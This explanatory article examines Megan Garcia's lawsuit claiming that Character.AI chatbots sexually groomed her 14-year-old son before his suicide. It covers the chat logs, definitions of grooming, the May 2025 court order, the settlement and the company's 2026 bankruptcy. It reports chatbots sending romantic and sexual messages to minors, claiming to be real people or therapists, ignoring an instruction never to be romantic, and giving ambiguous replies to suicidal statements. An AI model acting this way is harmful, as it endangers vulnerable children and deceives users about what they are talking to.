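# Megan Garcia's claim that Character.AI chatbots sexually groomed her son

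## What did Megan Garcia say happened to her son?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. For the last ten months of his life he had used Character.AI, an app where people text with chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app in October 2024, in what she describes as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. In September 2025 she told a Senate subcommittee that the company's chatbots had sexually groomed her son. Sexual grooming means winning a child's trust and making sexual contact seem normal in order to abuse the child. The term usually refers to the behavior of adults, and people dispute whether it fits software.

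Much of the public account of Setzer's last months comes from Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which sets out allegations she hoped to prove. Garcia supported it with screenshots and a transcript, but she made many of its assertions "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but cannot yet prove. The background pages of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) repeat the same account without testing it, because the defendants had asked the court to dismiss the suit, and a judge deciding such a request must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

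### The app and its makers

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, in November 2021. Both had been engineers at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, a large language model (a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to write replies). They wanted to release LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its policies on safety and fairness. They released Character.AI on the web in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and as a mobile app around May 2023.

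Google's cloud business began supplying Character.AI with computing power in May 2023 in exchange for a convertible note, a debt that the holder can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024, five months after Setzer's death, the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that Google had also contributed money, staff and technology from early on and was in effect a co-creator. Google said it neither made nor distributed the app.

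A chatbot on Character.AI is called a Character, and any user can make one. The creator gives it a name, a picture, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, an opening greeting and a longer "definition", which usually contains sample dialogue. The creator can share the Character or keep it private, but cannot read other people's conversations with it. The company's model generates everything the Character says except the greeting. Users can also give themselves a Persona, a name and self-description that affects the replies. Garcia wrote that only the defendants knew how much. Setzer had several Personas, including Daenero and Jaeden Targaryen, in the style of the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*. Most of his conversations were with Characters from that series, including Daenerys Targaryen.

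The screen looked like an ordinary messaging app, including the dots that appear while someone is typing, and replies contained hesitations such as "uhm". A line in small type reminded users that everything Characters say is made up. According to Garcia, many Characters insisted when asked that they were real people. The app was free, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for faster replies and extra features. Apple's App Store rated it 12+ for the whole period in which Setzer used it, and changed the rating to 17+ in about July 2024. Garcia alleged, on information and belief, that the company had misrepresented the app to get the 12+ rating.

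### April 2023 to February 2024

Garcia says her son first used Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. She also wrote that he downloaded the app from Apple's store, but if the mobile version came out in May, he may have started on the website. By May or June he had become withdrawn, was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the junior varsity basketball team. By August he had lost interest in his classes and was often tired. His school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class.

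When his parents took his phone, he looked for an old device to use in its place. He once borrowed his mother's computer because he had schoolwork, then used it to open a new email address and a new Character.AI account. In late 2023 he began paying for the subscription with a card meant for vending-machine snacks.

His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, talked to his parents about dopamine and social media addiction and advised that he spend less time on social media.

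On 23 February 2024, after he got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, his parents took his phone away and planned to keep it until the school year ended in May. Garcia later learned that he had then tried to reach the app through her Kindle and work computer. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany", the Daenerys Character. On 28 February he found the phone. Citing the police report, Garcia wrote that his last act was to log on and tell Dany he was coming home, and that the reply encouraged him. He died that evening.

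Garcia has not seen everything he wrote in those last minutes. She told the Senate that her lawyers have read more of the messages, but that the company has kept them from her by claiming they are trade secrets.

### Garcia's wording

The word "groomed" appears near the front of Garcia's 93-page complaint of 22 October 2024, in a summary of the negligence claims. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew or should have known that minors such as her son would be "groomed into sexually compromising situations". This allegation is about what the defendants could have foreseen for minors as a group. When she described her son's own conversations, she relied far more on "sexual abuse" and "exploitation", and the count based on criminal statutes has "sexual solicitation" in its title.

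Eleven months later, grooming had become central to Garcia's account. Her written *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), dated 16 September, states that Sewell spent his last months being "manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots". Speaking under oath that day, she changed this to "exploited and sexually groomed", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). The new wording probably means little, since each witness had five minutes and she trimmed the text throughout. The larger change is that she now described grooming as something that had happened to Sewell, rather than as a risk the defendants should have foreseen. No court had made that finding in the meantime, and the May 2025 order let most of the suit proceed without deciding what had happened.

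Both versions attribute the grooming to the chatbots, but also contain a sentence in which the companies "allowed sexual grooming".

### Four claims in one sentence

The accusation packs together four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

Garcia's most checkable claim is that Characters sent sexual messages to a child. Logs of the conversations exist, and she attached examples to her written testimony. She also alleged that her son had given his age in some of the chats. However, the app lets users rewrite a Character's reply, and some of the surviving messages are marked "edited".

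Whether those messages amounted to grooming depends on the definition and on the pattern of messages over time, including what came before the sexual content and who led the conversation toward it. A single explicit reply would be enough to prove that the app sent a child sexual material, but it would not settle whether grooming took place.

Garcia also accused the defendants of intentionally building a "deceptive and hypersexualized product". She had much more support for her weaker claim that they should have known what it would do. A research paper on LaMDA, co-written by Shazeer and De Freitas, had acknowledged that people bring social expectations to humanlike software even when they know it is not human. The paper is evidence that the founders understood that users could become attached to chatbots, but it falls short of showing that they knew of sexual chats with minors.

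Her tests come closer. In June 2024 a tester registered as a 13-year-old created a Character with an instruction never to be romantic or sexual, and it broke the instruction within a few exchanges. In August another tester, also registered as 13, spent just under an hour with Characters that the app had recommended. Some of the conversations became so explicit that the company's filter notice appeared eight times. The filter shows that the company was trying to block some of this material, so it must have known that its model produced it. But both tests took place months after Setzer's death, so they are only indirect evidence of how the app behaved in 2023.

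The claim that the app caused his death is the hardest to establish. Garcia based it on how quickly he declined after he started using Character.AI, his therapist's view that some sort of addiction was behind the decline, and his last conversation with the chatbot. The therapist's view is weaker support than it sounds, because it was about social media and the therapist did not know he used chatbots. Garcia's own complaint also insisted that Character.AI is not a social media product. The timing is some evidence, but a teenager may also turn to a chatbot because he is already struggling. Grooming was also only one of the ways Garcia said the app harmed him. Others were lost sleep, dependence on the app, a belief that the Daenerys Character was real, and the replies he got when he wrote about suicide. A reader could therefore accept that the app contributed to his death but reject the word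 "grooming", or the reverse.

### What "grooming" means

Psychologists mean a process with stages. The best-developed account is the Sexual Grooming Model of Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020), in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*. It has five:

1. The abuser selects a vulnerable child.
2. The abuser gains access to the child and isolates them from others.
3. The abuser builds trust and an emotional attachment.
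4. The abuser introduces sexual content and physical contact by degrees, so that the child becomes used to them.
5. After the abuse, the abuser works to keep the child silent or to continue.

The researchers drew up a list of 77 behaviours from earlier literature, asked 18 experts how relevant each was, and kept 42. "Validation" here means that the experts agreed on the contents, which is a fairly modest test. In *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming* (2021), the same three researchers, Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic, condensed the model into a definition of grooming as "the deceptive process used by sexual abusers to facilitate sexual contact with a minor".

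Winters and colleagues chose not to require that the process be fully conscious, because some offenders seem to follow a script without admitting to themselves where it leads. This makes a plan less necessary, but their definition still includes an abuser, so it does not obviously cover something with no aims at all. They also considered only in-person grooming. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* describes an online version that looks more like something that could happen on a chat app. The groomer sets up a confidential relationship, becomes pivotal in the child's life, finds out what the parents know, makes the relationship secret and exclusive, and then begins sexual conversation, which need not lead to a meeting.

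Criminal liability depends on a person's state of mind. *An analysis of child sexual grooming legislation in the United States* (Kaylor, Winters and colleagues, 2022) found that federal and state statutes varied widely, with no sign that legislators had drawn on grooming research. The federal offence applies to anyone who "knowingly persuades, induces, entices, or coerces" a minor into illegal sexual activity, and carries ten years to life in prison. Florida's applies to a person who knowingly uses a computer service to seduce or solicit a child. Prosecutors have to prove that the accused intended the abuse and took a substantial step towards it. A language model cannot have that intent in the sense the law requires, so an offence of this kind would require a human who had it.

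This bears on Garcia's best-known comparison, that an adult who had sent her son the same messages "would be in prison". That is quite plausible under some statutes. Minnesota makes it a felony for an adult to send a child messages describing sexual conduct if the adult intends to arouse anyone's sexual desire. It is less certain under the enticement laws, and Kaylor and colleagues mention several cases in which juries found that online conversation alone was not enough.

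Campaigners use "grooming" for something a product does to a child, whatever anyone intended. Garcia's written testimony cites ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a study by two advocacy groups whose researchers talked to Character.AI chatbots for 50 hours from accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*. The largest category, with 296, was "grooming and sexual exploitation". ParentsTogether Action counted each harmful reply as one instance, however long it was. But researchers who study grooming reserve the word for a relationship that develops, and use "solicitation" for sexual approaches that may happen only once. By that standard, the count measures how often the app produced harmful content for accounts registered to children, but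 doesn't show how often it groomed anyone.

Speakers at the Senate hearing used the word more broadly. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chair, listed "the grooming of children" among the ways companies design products to hold attention. Matthew Raine, whose son died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, said that the chatbot had "groomed" him to take his own life, with no sexual meaning. Garcia's testimony draws on all three senses. Her comparison with an adult offender fits the criminal-law sense, and her stress on chatbots "designed" to gain trust is the campaigners' argument. Her description of a companion that displaced her son's human relationships and engaged in sexual roleplay resembles the psychologists' stages, except that a company's software takes the place of the abuser.

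## What do the chat logs show, and does "grooming" describe them?

Whether "grooming" fits, in any sense of the word, depends on what the Characters wrote to Setzer, and only some of that is public. Garcia's lawyers published screenshots, one full conversation with the Daenerys Character and a few lines from his journal. The court quoted three exchanges, and newspapers printed others. He used the app for ten months, so this is probably a tiny sample, and Garcia's side chose much of it to support her case. Few of the messages have dates. Garcia dates one screenshot only to "sometime prior to his death" and another conversation to 2023.

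### Romance and role-play

The screenshots in Garcia's complaint come from conversations with Characters including a teacher called Mrs. Barnes and Daenerys, Viserys and Rhaenyra Targaryen. Setzer wrote under his Personas, and both sides described actions as well as speech, like two people writing a story together. Garcia alleges that the Characters initiated the sexual content.

Garcia's complaint picks out the Rhaenyra Character's lines from one exchange, but the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida later set out both sides in order. The scene opens with family affection between an aunt and her nephew. The Character makes it romantic first, Garcia's son's next message goes further, and the Character matches it. "Initiated" is therefore a fair word for this scene, but one scene is little evidence about the months of conversation around it.

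The Character also calls him a child in the same scene. This may only reflect the fiction, so it is poor evidence that the app had registered his real age. But the model continued a romantic scene with someone it addressed as a child, which is a failure regardless of the user's real age.

Garcia wrote that her son made clear "in multiple regards" that he was a minor, including by mentioning his age in chats, but her complaint does not quote him doing so at that point. The Independent's *The disturbing messages shared between AI Chatbot and teen who took his own life* attributes to him an exchange in which he tells the Daenerys Character that he is 14 and it continues a romantic scene. If the attribution is right, this is some of the most important evidence in the case. But the exchange may have come from a test account, because it includes the company's filter notice, which Garcia describes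 only in connection with tests that her side ran in August 2024.

The relationship with Daenerys was about more than sex. Garcia wrote that the Character told him it loved him, seemed to remember him and wanted him to be with it "no matter the cost". In an exchange the court quoted, it asked the 14-year-old to stay "faithful" and ignore romantic interest from other women, a request that would be ordinary between lovers in a fantasy novel. He had just written that his life was meaningless, promised not to hurt himself and asked the Character to promise the same.

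His journal is better evidence of what he felt than his messages, because he wrote it as himself. In the chats he was playing a part, so a declaration of love might have belonged to the story. One undated journal entry says that he could not go a day without the Character, and that both of them became depressed when they were apart. Elsewhere he listed things he was grateful for, including his life, sex, not being lonely and his experiences with Daenerys, so he seems to have counted the role-play as part of his own life.

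Garcia argued that her son was too young to understand that Daenerys was not real. The New York Times reported that he knew she was a chatbot, according to Futurism. Both could be partly right, because a boy can know that software is answering him and still believe that it misses him. The line about the Character's own depression suggests something like this.

### The exchanges about suicide

Garcia told the Senate that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a person who could help. No published message contradicts her, though several discourage self-harm.

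In an exchange from the Times report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he told the Daenerys chatbot that he sometimes thought about killing himself. It replied in an angry tone, telling him not to talk like that. It said it would not let him hurt himself or leave, and that it would die if it lost him. He responded by suggesting that they could die together.

Another reply is harder to interpret. According to Garcia's complaint, the Daenerys chatbot asked whether he had a plan, he said he was unsure that what he was considering would work, and it answered, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." The Independent printed a longer version with slightly different wording, in which the chatbot tells him not to talk that way before this sentence, and afterwards says "You can't think like that!" and that he is better than that. The sentence encourages him if read alone, but the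 full reply looks more like garbled discouragement. A suicidal teenager could still easily have taken it as encouragement.

Garcia also alleged that Daenerys kept returning to the subject of suicide after her son had raised it, and that in a 2023 conversation a Character did not address his repeated statements that he wanted to die and turned the exchange sexual. If her account of the 2023 conversation is accurate, it is more damaging than the disputed sentence, which can be read in more than one way.

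Even the replies that discouraged suicide had a serious fault. The chatbot stayed in character as Daenerys, told him to stay alive because otherwise she would lose him, and did not direct him to anyone outside the app. In October 2024, the company told The Independent that it had added a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line within the previous six months, after his death. This supports Garcia's complaint about missing safeguards. Outsiders still cannot verify her "never", because he also used Characters that posed as therapists, and she wrote that she did not have all of those conversations.

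The last messages are ambiguous too. He promised Daenerys that he would come home, and the Character asked him to do so as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he came right now, and it told him to. In CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Garcia said he had also written about being scared and missing Daenerys. She believes he expected to join the Character in its world. Taken alone, the published messages could pass for romantic role-play, and it isn't obvious that by "home" he meant death.

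But in a September 2025 filing, Garcia's lawyers described at least one other message, which he wrote to the Character minutes before he died, as their most significant evidence so far. Its words are blacked out in the public copy, and it seems to be part of what Garcia says the company is withholding as trade secrets. If he had plainly stated his intention to kill himself and the Character then told him to come home, the reply would be much harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

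### Who wrote the most explicit messages?

The company's main factual rebuttal is that Setzer edited some of the messages himself. In October 2024 Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told CBS News that an internal investigation had found "a number of instances" in which Setzer had rewritten the chatbot's replies to make them explicit. He concluded that "the most sexually graphic responses were not originated by the Character".

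CBS News carried no response to this claim from Garcia's side, but her earlier complaint had partly addressed it. She wrote that she could not tell whether the edited messages had originally been more or less harmful. She also said that, as far as she knew, none of the screenshots in the complaint had been altered unless they were labeled "edited".

Ruoti's claim covers only the most graphic replies. It leaves open who wrote the milder ones, including the romantic messages and the requests for loyalty, and the company offered no logs to support it. But edits could also affect messages that aren't labeled as edited. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a rewritten message can push the unedited replies after it in the same direction.

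Garcia's own lawyers state in their September 2025 filing that Setzer "created characters that produced sexually explicit exchanges". If so, he may have set up some of these scenes himself. That would not mean he determined everything that followed, since the Character in Garcia's June 2024 test broke its creator's instructions.

The full server logs could settle much of this if the company kept the original replies. They could show the text before each edit, the order of the messages, which Characters Garcia's son had made and how the conversations changed between April 2023 and February 2024. Garcia's lawyers have at least some of this material, since their filing cites spreadsheets for the explicit exchanges and the last message.

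### Tests on other accounts

Tests by other people clearly show that the app would produce sexual messages for a child's account without anyone rewriting its replies, but they cannot show what happened to Setzer.

Garcia's side ran about two hours of tests. In one conversation from August 2024, which became sexually explicit, the tester posing as a 13-year-old wrote 80 words and a Character called "CEO" wrote 4,135, about 98% of the text. But the tester addressed the Character as a father and several times invited it to continue. Garcia acknowledged that Characters started the sexual content in some of her tests and responded to flirtation in others.

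The app also recommended a "Step Sis" Character with a suggestive greeting to this account, whose owner had supposedly turned 13 that day. Another user probably wrote the greeting, but the company was responsible for the recommendation.

In a separate test in June, a user registered as a minor told a Character that they did not want to be here anymore, and the Character invited the user to come to its reality. This closely resembles Setzer's last exchange.

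The app may have been more graphic in 2023 than these tests show. Garcia cites App Store reviews from July and August 2024 in which users complained that the company had changed its filters and said the app used to be far more graphic. Angry reviews are weak evidence, but they suggest that her August testers used a stricter version than her son did.

The largest test is a study by ParentsTogether Action, whose researchers received a harmful reply about every four and a half minutes. Grooming and sexual exploitation made up 44% of these replies. All the conversations in the grooming category involved Characters with adult personas, so they resemble an adult approaching a child more closely than role-play between two supposed teenagers would. The study's main weakness is that the accounts were run by adults who knew what they were looking for and could keep a conversation going where a real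 child might have left or changed the subject. A few long conversations could also account for many of the grooming replies.

Other outsiders reported similar behavior. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism tested a chatbot modelled on Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. The chatbot had logged more than 3,000 conversations, and Fortune (2025) reported that it kept flirting with an adult journalist after she said she was a child. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company cites a letter in which Disney demanded the removal of its characters and alleged that the chatbots were sometimes "sexually exploitive". The letter is an accusation from a company protecting its brand, and adds little to the tests.

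Together, the tests make it hard to believe that Setzer's chats contained explicit messages only because he wrote them, but they do not show which ones he wrote.

### How well the record fits the stages of grooming

Emotional attachment is the part of the psychologists' model that fits best. The Daenerys character professed love, was always available and asked for loyalty, and Garcia's son became deeply attached, as his journal shows. Most people would readily call this a warning sign if an adult had been sending the messages.

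It is less certain that sexual content was introduced gradually. The Rhaenyra exchange moves gradually from affection to something sexual, but it is one scene. To show that Characters accustomed him to sexual content over time, Garcia would need dated logs with the edits marked. There was also no physical contact, although researchers do not consider it necessary for online grooming.

The effects on Garcia's son match the isolation seen in grooming, since he withdrew from his friends and family. Garcia argues that the company designed its chatbots to supplant human relationships, and the request to stay faithful is consistent with that. But in the exchanges that Garcia and the court quote, no Character tells him to distrust his family. Other parents made a similar allegation in a later suit that Michigan Public (2024) covered, saying a chatbot had convinced a 17-year-old that his family did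 not love him.

There is even less evidence of an abuser's efforts to keep a child silent. Setzer hid his use of the app, but the Character doesn't ask him to in any quoted message. Its appeals for him to return might count as an attempt to continue the relationship, though they were also a natural part of the story.

Selection hardly fits. No Character picked him out because he was vulnerable, and the same model was talking to millions of other people. One could argue that a product open to every teenager doesn't need to select anyone, because vulnerable children will find it themselves. That may make the product more dangerous, but it differs from the process the psychologists described.

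The public record suggests that the relationship was sexualized and exclusive, and that it had many of the effects grooming has on a child. It does not show the full sequence of steps in grooming, and some of the gaps would probably remain even if the company released every message.

### The comparison with an adult

Garcia argues that an adult who sent these messages would be in prison. Her argument is strongest on the effect on the child. She told CBS News that to a child, such a conversation is just like one with a person, and Setzer's journal supports this, at least about his feelings. Her comparison also answers the objection that he took part willingly. If a 14-year-old starts a sexual role-play with an adult, the adult has to stop, even if the child is enthusiastic or the setting is fictional.

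The edited messages are a problem for the comparison with grooming, because an adult who sends a child an explicit message has chosen to send it. If Setzer rewrote a reply, nobody sent him those words. The app would still be at fault for letting a child write them and then continuing the scene, but that is a different fault from the one Garcia describes.

The larger difference is intent. A groomer's kindness is deceptive because it serves a hidden purpose. The model behind Daenerys was generating a plausible next message for a romantic character, and there is no evidence that it produced affectionate messages to reach a later sexual goal. Even offenders who hide their aims from themselves have desires that explain their behavior. Without such a motive, "grooming" describes the conversations' possible effect on Setzer better than it describes the software's behavior.

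Garcia's lawyers have increasingly directed the accusation at the people behind the chatbots, who did have purposes. In their September 2025 filing, they argue that Shazeer knew language models could produce sexual and harmful messages and released one to minors anyway. Shazeer denied under oath that he had founded the company to develop dangerous technology. Even if the lawyers are right, they are describing recklessness about a known risk, whereas an adult groomer wants the abuse to happen. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at Character.AI wanted that.

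## What did the court decide, and how did the case end?

Garcia's suit was settled before trial, so no judge or jury weighed the chat logs or decided what the people behind Character.AI had intended. The most important ruling came on 21 May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the suit. She considered only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, added up to a plausible legal claim, so Garcia could still have lost at trial.

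### The free-speech defense

In its motion to dismiss of 24 January 2025, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including a court's power to award damages for it. The company argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbots write, much as readers have a right to books, so it did not need to claim that a chatbot has rights.

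Similar arguments had often succeeded in cases about older media. Courts had rejected a suit by a mother who blamed Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide, and another by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. Conway cited both cases, along with one about Tupac Shakur's music. The company compared its Characters to computer-controlled figures in video games, and compared chatting with them to talking to people on social media. If Conway had accepted the company's argument, the suit would have ended there, regardless of what the Characters had written to Setzer.

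Garcia's lawyers replied that the company could not assert its users' rights, and that chatbot output is not speech unless someone intends to express something by it.

Conway rejected the first reply, which was a significant win for the company. People normally cannot go to court over someone else's rights, but judges make exceptions for sellers whose customers would lose access to something. Her main example was a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. She wrote that Character Technologies was in a similar position.

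Conway then asked whether the output is speech at all. She agreed with the company that the test Garcia's lawyers proposed was designed for conduct, such as burning a flag. But she reasoned that words also have to express something to count as speech, and that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did not accept their comparison to video games as enough. When the Supreme Court protected games in 2011, it explained that they communicate ideas, as books and films do, through things like characters, dialogue and plot, and Conway wanted a similar explanation for chatbots. The company could presumably have offered one, since Setzer's role-play had characters, dialogue and some plot, but it would still have had to say whose ideas they communicated.

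Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media sites moderate posts. Barrett wrote that if a company builds an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. She questioned whether the same is true if the owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what is hateful, because perhaps no human being has then chosen to exclude any particular view. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second example "at this stage of the litigation", so she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

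Barrett's opinion only weakly supports this, because she asked a question without answering it and was writing about software that removes other people's posts, whereas Character.AI generates new sentences. Conway's own reasoning also contains a tension. When she let the company rely on its users' rights, she quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment protects "speech," not speakers. If the listener's right is what counts, it is less obvious why a human must have chosen the words. One answer is that listeners only have a right to hear speech if somebody is communicating, and with Character.AI it is hard to say who is. The company did not choose the sentences, and a Character's creator shapes its personality but writes none of its replies after the greeting.

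### What happened to the sexual messages

The claim closest to grooming was negligence per se, which treats a defendant as negligent for breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim. The law here was Florida Statute 847.0135(5)(a), which applies to a person who intentionally simulates sexual activity live over the internet and knows, or should know, that a child under 16 is watching on a screen. The offense is a form of lewd exhibition, so proving it would not require evidence that someone had first won the child's trust.

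The company said Garcia had not described any simulated sexual activity. Conway looked at several exchanges, including the Daenerys Character's request that Setzer stay faithful and the romantic scene with the Rhaenyra Character, but did not decide whether they qualified. Each side had offered only "conclusory statements" on the point, so she let the claim proceed.

The ruling meant only that the company had not given the judge a good enough reason to throw the claim out. Garcia would later have had to show that typed narration can be a live simulation of a sexual act, that a defendant had simulated it intentionally, and that this defendant had reason to know the user was under 16. The messages Setzer edited would have made the second point harder to prove.

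Garcia's product liability claims did not depend on intent in this way. Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning. The company said Character.AI was a service, and courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway followed a Florida trial court that had allowed someone hit by a Lyft driver to sue over the Lyft app, on the theory that its design had distracted the driver. She held that Character.AI was a product only insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

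Conway let Garcia base her defect claims on the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the human mannerisms programmed into the Characters, and users' inability to exclude indecent content, but not on what the Characters wrote about sex and suicide. Garcia therefore could not argue that a sexual message was itself a defect, but she could argue that a defect had let it reach her son. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

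This distinction works well for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a Character writes. It works less well for human mannerisms, because a Character's "uhm" is part of the text. At trial, the company would probably have argued that Garcia's objection to the mannerisms was really an objection to the text.

### The other claims

Conway called the complaint "not a model of clarity", but she let nearly all of it proceed. She found no authority for the theory that the company's control over the app created a duty to Setzer like the one a hospital owes a patient in its custody. But Garcia's allegation that the defendants knew the app was risky when they released it was enough for an ordinary negligence claim. The failure-to-warn claim also survived.

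Garcia's claim under Florida's law on deceptive business practices also went forward, because she alleged that many Characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as therapists. Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son thought the therapist Characters were licensed. The court also allowed a claim for unjust enrichment, over his subscription fees and personal data, to go forward.

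Google remained a defendant. Garcia had alleged that it supplied technology for the app and computing services the app needed to run, while its own researchers knew of the dangers. If true, these allegations could make Google liable both as a component maker and for aiding and abetting. The two founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway let Garcia gather evidence on that question and allowed the founders to raise it again after 90 days.

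Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress for good. In Florida, this claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and everything here had happened through a phone or another device. Earlier decisions had held that even explicit sexual remarks and propositions were not enough. The claim also failed because the company's conduct was directed at Setzer and his mother was not present. Conway cited a case in which the parents of a sexually abused girl had lost for the same reason. The dismissal is therefore very little evidence of how bad the chats were, since Florida's rule can defeat parents' claims even when the abuse is not in doubt.

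### What the order left open

Conway declined to decide, on the arguments she had, whether chatbots have free-speech protection, and the company could have raised the question again later with better arguments. In a footnote that may confuse readers, she wrote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. But the company based its defense on its users' rights, which she had just allowed it to assert.

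Conway did not find that anyone had groomed Setzer, and the word "grooming" does not appear in her 49-page order. She repeated Garcia's account of the chats without assessing whether it was true, and the company had not yet had to respond with evidence.

Some of the order's critics also treat it as more final than it was. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, filed a brief supporting an immediate appeal. It warned of "the implications of holding AI outputs are not speech", though Conway had not held that. FIRE mainly argued that putting words together to convey a message is the essence of speech, whatever tool someone uses. It also feared that an early decision about a new technology could become the default for decades, and that the government could gain almost unlimited power over what people learn from AI.

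The worry about defaults is reasonable, even if Conway meant her view to be provisional. FIRE's argument about tools is less convincing here. It works well for someone who uses a chatbot to draft a speech, because that person has a message to convey. But Setzer was receiving the chatbot's output, and the argument does not settle who was conveying a message to him.

Defendants normally cannot appeal a decision like this one until the case is over. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a court can make an exception if the appeal depends on a debatable legal question and an early answer might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early. FIRE's account does not give the outcome, but the suit was still before Conway when the parties settled, and news reports of the settlement mention no ruling by a higher court.

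JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes a different objection from John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. He opposes strict liability for AI, under which a company can owe damages even if it was not careless. He thinks courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences and could discourage systems that do more good than harm. This objection would count against some of Garcia's product claims whether or not chatbot output is speech. It is much weaker against her negligence claims, which required her to show that the defendants had failed to take reasonable care.

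### The settlement

The settlement became public on 7 January 2026, when a court filing showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google, ABC17 News reported. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. According to Dawn, the Florida filing called the deal a "mediated settlement in principle", so the parties had agreed to settle but still had to complete the paperwork. Conway dismissed the suit the same day. JURIST reported that the parties had 90 days to finalize the agreement, or to reopen the case if they had good cause.

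The Associated Press (2026) found no specific terms in any of the filings. It is less clear whether the filings mentioned liability. *Google and Character.AI Reach Settlements in Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, refers to "no admission of liability stated in the documents", which could mean that the defendants expressly denied liability or that the filings did not mention it. There is no public sign that the defendants admitted anything.

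About a week later, in a joint statement quoted by Legal Newsline, the company and the law center representing the families referred to "alleged injuries to minors" and praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. Parties often negotiate such statements as part of a deal, so the praise does not show that Garcia's lawyers had changed their minds about what happened to Setzer. The settlement is poor evidence for either side, since defendants often pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial they might win.

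In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) gives a later date, writing in November 2026 that Garcia's case was "settled and dismissed last month". This may refer to a final dismissal after the paperwork was complete.

Because the case settled, Conway will not revisit the free-speech question. Her order remains one trial judge's provisional view, which other judges can cite but do not have to follow.

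### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

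Garcia's suit probably contributed to the legal part of this. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, reports that several states began investigating the company after a 2024 wrongful death suit whose description matches hers. But the company did not say how much the lawsuits had cost, and losses of that size could have bankrupted it anyway.

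On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney, which had once demanded that the company remove its characters, won a license to some of the technology for $20 million. Judge Brendan Shannon still has to approve both sales, and has a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

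The chat records became the main point of dispute. Forty-two attorneys general tried to stop the company from selling users' conversations without stronger privacy protections. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that an earlier $10 million offer had put no privacy limits on the buyer. The company then said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that adult users' chats would go to the buyer with the app, but under-18 accounts and associated data would not. It did not say what would happen to the data left behind.

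Setzer's chats should be among the excluded data if the company still has them and recorded his real age, since he would now be 17. But he opened more than one account, and the company could treat any account with a false adult birth date as an adult's. Jones notes that it is still unclear whether his chats remain in the company's dataset and whether the company trained its models on them. If it did, deleting the chats might not remove every trace of them from the models. The attorneys general have asked Shannon to also exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale.

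Deleting minors' chats would protect many children's privacy, but it could also destroy the best evidence of who wrote the explicit messages to Setzer, apart from any copies Garcia's lawyers have kept.

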